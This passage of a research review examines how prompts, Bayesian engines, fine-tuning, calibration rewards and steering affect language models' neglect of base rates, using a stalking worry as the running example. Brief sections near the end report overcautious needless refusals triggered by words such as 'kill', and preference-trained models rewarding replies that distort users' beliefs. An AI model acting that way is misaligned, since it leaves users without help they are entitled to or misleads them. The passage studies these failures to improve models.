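Bini and colleagues got slightly better results with a single sentence that told 12 models to think of themselves as a rational investor who maximises expected utility. Maximising expected utility means choosing the action with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. The share of rational answers to the ten questions about beliefs, only one of which concerned base rate neglect, rose by 3.3 percentage points, a weakly significant gain.

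This role is more relevant to choosing a precaution than to estimating a danger, because expected utility, the reasoning behind the action threshold, takes the probability as given. Bini and colleagues also spelled out the calculation in four steps, but this did not help on the gambles. The steps were to list the outcomes, value each one, weight it by its probability and add up the results. A role might prompt a model to consider the base rate, but it adds no knowledge of how common stalking is.

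### Asking for steps and counts

Asking the model to work step by step addresses the third demand, combining the base rate with the evidence. This works well when the prompt supplies all the numbers, as in Jhang's study.

A prompt can also ask for natural frequencies, which are counts of cases and help people with such problems. Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, tried this with a children's puzzle about a card hidden in one of three books. The card is next to the cat 90% of the time, but the cat says it isn't. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it is elsewhere.

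Out of 100 cases, the card is next to the cat in 90, and the cat denies it in 18 of them. The card is elsewhere in the other 10, and the cat truthfully says so in 9. So 18 of the 27 denials are lies, and there is a 67% chance that the card is in the book beside the cat.

Araya gave the puzzle to Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 in February 2025. Without a hint, they chose the right book in two of four runs, and none of them used counts. o3-mini relied on the cat, much as people rely on the witness in the taxi-cab problem. Three more prompts asked in turn for natural frequencies, plastic blocks to represent the cases, and blocks in two colours. All nine answers named the right book, but only five contained a sound calculation. In one response, DeepSeek R1 wrote more than 7,000 words, repeatedly switched from counts back to percentages and arrived at a 50% chance.

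Even the nine right answers are weak evidence. The 90% base rate alone points to the right book, so a model could ignore the cat and still be correct. The user also asked whether that book was the right answer, so a model that simply agreed would have passed too.

Expressing probabilities as counts might help a model combine numbers it already has. As Jhang notes, counts also require fewer calculation steps, so any gain doesn't necessarily mean that counts are more natural for models, as they are for people. A woman's account of a grey car contains no such numbers, and a model that uses a hypothetical group of 1,000 similar women must still estimate how many of them have a stalker.

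### Asking for a reference class first

Professional forecasters often begin with how frequently similar events have happened and only then consider the details. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested a prompt based on this habit, in which they asked the model "what is the historical frequency of similar events?" and told it to adjust from there. They compared this prompt and 36 others with a plain request for a probability, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions about events the models could not have seen in training.

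The study used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. The table shows how much some of the prompts changed the score.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Frequency-based reasoning | −0.014 |
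| Base rate first | −0.011 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.011 |
| Several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

None of the four improvements was statistically significant in the main analysis, but the harm from the Bayesian prompt was. Forecasts made with that prompt were less accurate and more extreme, averaging 19.9 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain request. This may be because the models had to invent the likelihood ratios. A follow-up that included OpenAI's o1 found no prompt that reliably helped.

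Some of the questions were about whether a temperature or an interest rate would be higher a week later. The historical frequency of such increases is probably near one half, so starting from it changes little. Starting from the base rate should matter more for a danger that affects one person in a hundred, but this study can't confirm that.

Asking the model for a reference class addresses the second demand, because the model no longer has to think of the base rate unprompted. It also lets the user see and question the figure, which can expose a failure of the first demand. Prompts can shift a model's prior, as happened in the radiology study when Claude was told what kind of clinic the patients came from. The story can still distort the figure, as the description of Adam seemed to do in Li and Rui's test. A developer could guard against this by having the model state the rate in a separate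 conversation, before it reads the story.

### Taking the arithmetic away from the model

A developer can also leave the calculation to an ordinary program. Letting a model run its own code is one way to do this. Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MOBAYES*, go further and give the language model no part in the probabilities at all. Their system, MoBayes, interviews a patient as follows:

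1. A separate program, the engine, starts with a prior for each disease and a table of how often each symptom occurs with it.
2. The language model reads the patient's opening complaint and turns it into a list of symptoms, each with a confidence level.
3. The engine updates the probability of every disease and picks the question that it expects to reduce the uncertainty most.
4. The language model puts this question into plain words and converts the patient's reply into another entry on the list.
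5. After a minimum number of questions, the engine names a disease if its probability has passed a set threshold. If none passes before the questions run out, it gives no diagnosis.

The language model never sees the probabilities. The confidence level, c, reduces the weight of vague answers:

effective likelihood = c × P(answer | disease) + (1 − c)

The same formula would work for the grey car. If the woman is certain it was the same car, c is 1 and the posterior is 7.5%, as before. If she only thinks so, MoBayes would set c at 0.5. The likelihoods of 0.80 and 0.10 then become 0.90 and 0.55, so their ratio falls from 8 to about 1.6 and the posterior falls to 1.6%.

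Kesmen and colleagues tested MoBayes on sets of 50 simulated patients. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was right. Each row compares MoBayes, using a small, cheap language model, with a large model from the same company that ran the whole interview alone.

| Source of the engine's tables | MoBayes | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|
| About a million records from the same collection as the test patients | 78% | 60% |
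| Written by GPT-5.4 | 70% | 72% |
| Written by Gemini 3.1 | 64% | 70% |

In the first row, a small model with good tables beat a much larger one without them, at about a fourteenth of the cost per patient. But the tables gave MoBayes information that the large model did not have. When the large model wrote the tables itself, the advantage disappeared. The engine still helped the small OpenAI model, which was right only 52% of the time on its own, but made almost no difference to the small Google model, which was right 62% of the time.

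These tests also favored the engine, which assumes that symptoms are independent once the disease is known. The researchers generated the patients in the last two rows by drawing each symptom independently, but signs of stalking are often not independent.

MoBayes always uses a prior and combines the figures itself, so it meets two of the three demands by design. The third, knowing the right figures, depends on its tables. When Kesmen and colleagues ran each engine on patients generated from the other company's tables, accuracy fell from 70% to 52% and from 64% to 42%. Part of the drop came from symptoms that one set of tables included and the other lacked. For the symptoms they shared, the two sets differed by about 7 percentage points on average. A difference of that size can change the result substantially. If the grey car turned up in 3% of harmless cases instead of 10%, its likelihood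 ratio would be 27 instead of 8, and a 1% prior would rise to 21%.

Nobody has reliable tables for stalking. A language model could write them, and experts could then at least inspect and correct each number, which they can't do with a judgement that is implicit in a chatbot's reply.

In these tests, MoBayes was right for 70% of patients whether its prior used the real frequencies of the diseases or treated them all as equally common, probably because the answers to its 12 or more questions outweighed the prior. Someone who describes two or three worrying details gives an engine much less evidence, so a wrong prior would skew the result more.

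The language model can also give the engine bad evidence. In 41 of the 83 wrong diagnoses that Kesmen and colleagues examined, the system had recorded several symptoms the patient did not have. If a language model turned "my stalker was outside again" into a confirmed sighting of a stalker, the engine would calculate correctly from a false premise.

### Warning signs and link checks for scams

Prompts for detecting scams usually try to improve the evidence. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,742 messages, which annotators labelled as scams (1,295), clean (645) or uncertain (802). The models had to choose from the same three labels.

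One prompt listed 12 common signs of a scam, such as urgency, unsolicited contact and requests for unusual payments. Another added a website-checking service's verdict on any links, with an instruction to answer "scam" if a link was unsafe. A third asked for the best argument for and the best argument against the message being a scam. In the table, the first figure is the share of scams the model missed, and the second is the share of all other messages it wrongly labelled as scams. Both follow from the published precision and recall.

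| Prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8%, 52% | 17%, 37% | 12%, 41% |
| List of warning signs | 13%, 37% | 8%, 49% | 11%, 39% |
| Link verdicts | 32%, 20% | 90%, 2% | 51%, 11% |
| Arguments for and against | 19%, 29% | 36%, 13% | 16%, 30% |

The list of warning signs had no consistent effect. It made Llama less likely to call a message a scam and GPT-4 Turbo more likely, while GPT-4o barely changed. Link verdicts and opposing arguments reduced false alarms in all three models but also made them miss more scams. With link verdicts, GPT-4 Turbo missed nine scams in ten. The models may have treated the absence of an unsafe link as a sign that a message was safe, although many scams contain no link.

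The false-alarm figures overstate the problem, because the annotators could not classify more than half of the "other" messages either. The models are also old. Still, developers have to measure both kinds of error, because counting only false alarms would have made the link verdicts look like a great success.

All three prompts are meant to help a model weigh the evidence, which is part of combining it with the base rate. None of them mentions how common scams are, and neither did the retrieved scam examples in the study by Chan and Chan. The list of signs also omits how often each sign appears in legitimate messages, which is required to calculate a likelihood ratio. For example, it includes "official-looking communications", but real messages from a bank look official too.

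### A prompt for a stalking question

The following prompt combines several of these ideas. It is an illustration, and no one has tested whether it improves a model's answers.

> The same grey car has been behind me on three evenings this week, and a man at my gym seems to know which street I live on. Could he be following me? Please give me the most plausible innocent and worrying explanations, and tell me how well each fits what I have described. Say which group of people you are comparing me with, roughly how many of them turn out to have a stalker, and how reliable that figure is. Then give me a range for the probability that he is following me, and tell me which new facts would raise or lower it most. Finally, suggest precautions worth taking even at the low end of your range, and warn me about any step that could make things worse if the danger is real.

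Asking for rival explanations makes the model account for how often the same things happen to people who are safe. Asking for a reference class brings in the base rate and lets the user see where it came from. If the model hasn't learned the rate, the prompt can't supply it, but a developer could let the model look up official statistics.

When the prior is uncertain, a range reflects that uncertainty better than a single figure. For the grey car, a prior of 1% gives a posterior of 7.5%, and a prior of 10% gives 47%. But Jhang's test of weighted estimates showed that asking for more numbers can reduce accuracy, so a researcher should compare the range with a single estimate.

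Asking for precautions separates what the user should do from what they should believe, because writing down the number plate is worthwhile whether the probability is at the low or high end of that range.

Few frightened people would write such a careful message, so a developer would have to put these requests into the assistant's standing instructions. A researcher could test the instructions by running the helpline experiment with and without them and comparing how fully the model's estimates respond to the stated base rate. The test should also include stories with strong evidence, such as a signed threat, to check that the instructions do not simply make the model calmer about every story.

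## Training remedies

Prompts work only if someone writes them, and they don't change the model itself. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further, so that it handles probabilities better whatever the user types. To do this, they have to decide what counts as the right answer. For the woman who keeps seeing the grey car, it could be whether the man was in fact following her, or the probability that a perfect reasoner would have given from the facts she gave, which was 7.5%.

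### Copying an ideal reasoner

Of the 107 women in the first example who saw the car on three evenings, 8 were in danger. A model trained on outcomes would see the same story 107 times, with the answer "stalker" 8 times and "coincidence" 99 times. It could learn the proportion from enough examples, but each individual answer looks certain. A model trained on an ideal reasoner's answers would see 7.5% as the answer every time.

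*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on a flight-booking task. A simulated traveller has fixed preferences, hidden from the assistant, about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller wanted. The ideal reasoner is a program that starts by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each choice.

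In "oracle teaching", the model copied an assistant that always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. In "Bayesian teaching", it copied the ideal reasoner, including its early wrong guesses, made when it had little evidence. The table shows how often each model then picked the right flight from new sets of three after five rounds. Guessing would score 33%, and the ideal reasoner scored 81%.

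| Model | Before fine-tuning | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training the model on educated guesses worked better than training it on an oracle's correct answers, probably because the oracle's early picks relied on knowledge that the model could not have had.

Some of the skill carried over to other tasks. When recommending hotels, Gemma scored 66% after Bayesian teaching on flights, 53% after oracle teaching and 37% before either. For real products in a simulated web shop, the figures were 73%, 61% and 54%. The shopping result matters more here because an ideal reasoner is hard to program for shopping, as it is for judging the risk of stalking.

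However, Bayesian teaching corrected a fault closer to the opposite of base rate neglect. The original models barely learned from the traveller's choices. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) explains that models often fall back on general assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight. When 500 real people played the traveller, the original models did well after one round, apparently because many people do want cheap flights, but did not improve after that.

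The main experiments also treated every set of preferences as equally common, so the models never had to account for a rare possibility. Teachers with other priors worked about as well, but none taught a model about a 1% danger. Such a teacher would have to give probabilities, because its best guess about each of the 107 women would be "coincidence", and a model that copied only those guesses would learn never to suspect a stalker.

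### Inside the trained models

A model could imitate the ideal reasoner's choices without forming similar beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models* (October 2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked for such beliefs inside the fine-tuned versions of Gemma. On the flight task, the Bayesian-taught version agreed with the ideal reasoner 84% of the time and the oracle-taught version 69%, while the original was close to chance.

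A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. The researchers trained simple decoders to predict from these numbers what the ideal reasoner would believe about the traveller. In the middle layers, starting at about the 15th of 42, the decoders could partly recover both the prior (the belief before the last choice) and the posterior (the belief after it). The recovered beliefs were closer to the correct ones in the Bayesian-taught model.

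A decoder can find information that a model never uses, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also altered the prior by blending in the internal signals of a different belief, such as a strong preference for low prices. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayesian-taught model scored 77% on this test, while the oracle-taught model scored 52%, close to chance.

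Finally, they gave the decoded beliefs to an ordinary program, which calculated the best flight. This raised the oracle-taught model's agreement with the ideal reasoner by 9 percentage points, but the Bayesian-taught model's by only 2. The oracle-taught model apparently held information it did not use, like the models in Li and Rui's study, which could estimate how common a field of study was but did not apply the figure to Adam.

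Even the Bayesian-taught model was overconfident. It gave its chosen flight an average probability of 74%, compared with 46% for the ideal reasoner, although the 46% depends on how the researchers converted beliefs into choices. Overconfidence does little harm when the model only has to name one flight, but it matters much more when a woman asks how likely it is that a man is following her.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

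In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually give reasoning models 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then scores as high as a well-founded answer, and expressing doubt doesn't raise the score.

The Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome that Schoenegger and colleagues used to grade forecasts, offers a way round this when it serves as a penalty. Suppose that a model believes there is a 7.5% chance that the man is following the woman, and that it reports a probability of q. Its expected penalty is:

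0.075 × (1 − q)² + 0.925 × q²

If a model believes the probability is 7.5% and is scored by squared error, reporting 7.5% gives an expected penalty of 0.069. Reporting 0% gives 0.075, 50% gives 0.25, and 89% gives 0.73. In general, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the model's belief and q is the probability it reports. Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p, so reporting its actual belief always gives the model the lowest expected penalty.

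Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted this penalty from the usual reward. Their model gives an answer and its confidence, q, that the answer is right:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. An answer with probability p of being right, given with honest confidence, scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the most likely answer always has the highest average score. A model can avoid the penalty by stating 0% confidence in an answer it knows is wrong, but it then scores 0.

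One test of the method used Qwen2.5-7B and questions that were often missing some of the necessary information. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points. With the new reward, the gap was 3 points, and accuracy hardly changed (62.1% instead of 63.0%). On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gap was 40 points before training, 46 after ordinary training and 21 with the new reward. That is a large improvement, but an error of 21 points would still be nearly three times the size of a 7.5% risk.

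The later paper *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by also using the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning. Ordinary rewards tend to concentrate a model's probability on a single answer, which would be unhelpful for a story with several plausible explanations. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the idea to address this problem.

### Why rare dangers are hard to learn

On average, Damani and colleagues' model answered more than half of the questions correctly. But when a danger is rare, a model can score well by always answering "almost never". The table shows the average Brier penalty for four ways of answering about the 1,000 worried women from the first example, 10 of whom are in danger.

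| Way of answering | Probability if she has seen the sign | Probability if she hasn't | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.0100 |
| Always the base rate | 1% | 1% | 0.0099 |
| Bayes' rule | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.0094 |
| Base rate ignored | 89% | 18% | 0.109 |

A model that ignored the base rate would get more than ten times the penalty of one that used Bayes' rule, so this reward could be very effective against false alarms. But it would do little to teach the model to recognise real stalkers. A model that always answers 1% would reduce its penalty by only about 5% if it switched to the correct answers, so a trainer might not notice that a model had stopped using the evidence. Trainers should therefore check separately whether women in danger get higher probabilities than women who are not.

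A logarithmic score is more sensitive here. It penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The same change reduces this penalty by about 24%, and a model that answered 0% about a real stalker would receive an infinite penalty. Damani and colleagues avoided this score because, combined with a reward for correctness, it can favour deliberately wrong answers. That problem would disappear if the question were fixed ("Is he following me?") and the model chose only the probability.

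### Better estimates do not guarantee better advice

Someone who gets an accurate probability still needs sensible advice. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models separately to estimate probabilities and to decide what to do about them. They used tables of invented data, descriptions of weather that might bring hail, and clinical notes about patients who might have a respiratory infection. All the cases came from known statistical models, so the researchers could reward estimates for being close to the true probability without waiting for an outcome. They also set the penalties for false alarms and missed cases, which determined how high the probability had to be before the model should act.

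Training Qwen3-8B on probabilities alone made its estimates more accurate in all three areas. But when the researchers asked for decisions in a separate conversation, these improved much less than the estimates. Training on decisions alone improved the decisions but left the estimates almost as inaccurate as before, which suggests the model had learned a shortcut. When half the training examples rewarded estimates and half rewarded decisions, both improved, whether or not the model could see its earlier estimate.

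A model trained only to give good safety advice might therefore learn to recommend writing down the number plate but still call the driver a stalker. A developer would need to reward both the advice and the assessment of the driver. This study also used action thresholds from 10% to 90%, so it did not test precautions worth taking when the chance of danger is 2%.

Sun and colleagues found a similar gap in a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model made no serious errors on the simplest problems when reasoning was on. It chose the action that fitted the probability in only 87% to 90% of cases when reasoning was off, even if the prompt supplied the probability.

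### Steering a model while it answers

Activation steering changes a model's internal signals as it writes, without retraining it. Huang and colleagues built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut. They averaged the difference in signals between the two versions, then subtracted a multiple of that average from the model's signals as it answered new questions.

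Pushing the models' internal signals in a learned direction reduced judgement biases by 27.9% on average in Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. Llama lost less than one percentage point on 25 tests of other abilities, but Qwen lost 19.0 points. Random directions also reduced bias, and the learned direction achieved only 1.6% more, so much of the effect may have come from disturbing the model rather than from removing a particular bias.

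The 27.9% is again an average for a whole family of biases, so base rate neglect may have changed by more or less than that, or even got worse. For judgement biases, the prompt that encouraged the shortcut told the model that "prior examples of similar situations" are often reliable guides, and the other prompt told it that they are not. A base rate is calculated from such examples, so steering a model away from them could make it less likely to consider how many worried women turn out to have a stalker. Researchers who want to use steering against base rate neglect should build each pair from a prompt that uses a base rate and one that ignores it.

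### What users reward

Ordinary training can work against all these remedies. Developers often collect people's choices between replies, train a separate preference model to predict those choices, and use its scores as the reward. The people choosing usually don't know whether the danger was real. A woman who gives a thumbs-up to "this is stalking" is rating how the reply seemed to her that evening, and she may not learn for months whether the man was just a neighbour.

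Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their picture of the facts, and also when they let the assistant make moral judgements or personal decisions for them or seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. People who have been misled usually don't know it, whereas users may notice that they sent a message they didn't mean.

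These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a preference model on artificial prompts. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply more likely to distort the user's judgement. This is evidence that preference training can fail to correct the problem, but not that it makes a typical model worse.

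Training for caution could also raise a model's estimates of danger. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes needless refusals as cases where a model's implicit estimate of the probability of harm is too high, sometimes because of a single word such as "kill". Words such as "following" and "tracking" might have a similar effect when a model judges a user's story, though nobody seems to have tested this.

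Sharma and colleagues note that training now often includes artificial examples generated from a developer's model specification or constitution, a document that describes how the model should behave. A general rule about honesty in that document gives little guidance when a user accuses someone who can't reply. A more useful rule would have the model separate what the user saw from what she concluded, and require stronger evidence for calling a man a stalker than for suggesting a precaution. The examples could include the same story with different base rates, so that the model learns to change its conclusion while keeping its advice the same.

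### The lack of cases with known outcomes

The flight study used travellers with known preferences, and Sun and colleagues used cases with known probabilities. For stalking and partner abuse, researchers appear to have no comparable set of cases in which they know both what the user wrote and what was really happening.

Privacy is one obstacle to finding out what happened to users after a conversation. Sharma and colleagues could study only single conversations, so they could not follow up with users. A researcher who did follow up would need users' consent, and a message asking "Was your partner abusive?" could endanger a woman if her partner reads it. The partner has not consented either, and the researcher's records would contain an accusation against him that may be false.

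The sample would also have to be large. If 1% of the women who ask are right, researchers would have to follow 50,000 of them to find 500 real cases. It would be easier to collect 500 real cases and 500 harmless ones, but a model trained on that mixture could learn that half of all such worries are justified. If it did, its estimate for the grey car, which has a likelihood ratio of 8, would be 89%, the same as if it had neglected the base rate. The trainers would have to correct for the mixture, in this example by dividing the odds by 99.

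Official records would introduce a different error, because most stalking victims do not tell the police. If police files contained only 30% of the real cases and the trainers counted everyone else as safe, the correct answer for the grey car would seem to be 2.2% instead of 7.5%. A model trained on those files could score very well and still be far too reassuring. Help can also hide the risk, as with the child welfare records, because a warning that kept a woman safe may look like a false alarm.

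Artificial cases could fill part of the gap. Experts could specify how common stalking is and how often each sign appears with and without it, and a language model could turn the resulting cases into stories. The clinical notes in Sun and colleagues' study were produced in a similar way, from a model of disease that experts had designed. A model trained on these stories could learn to adjust its answer when the base rate changes, but it could not learn the true likelihood ratios, because the ratios behind the stories would be the experts' guesses.

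Scams are a better place to start than danger from a partner, because researchers wouldn't have to ask people about their relationships. A bank can check whether it sent a particular text, so researchers could label thousands of suspicious messages within days and keep the real proportion of fakes in the data.
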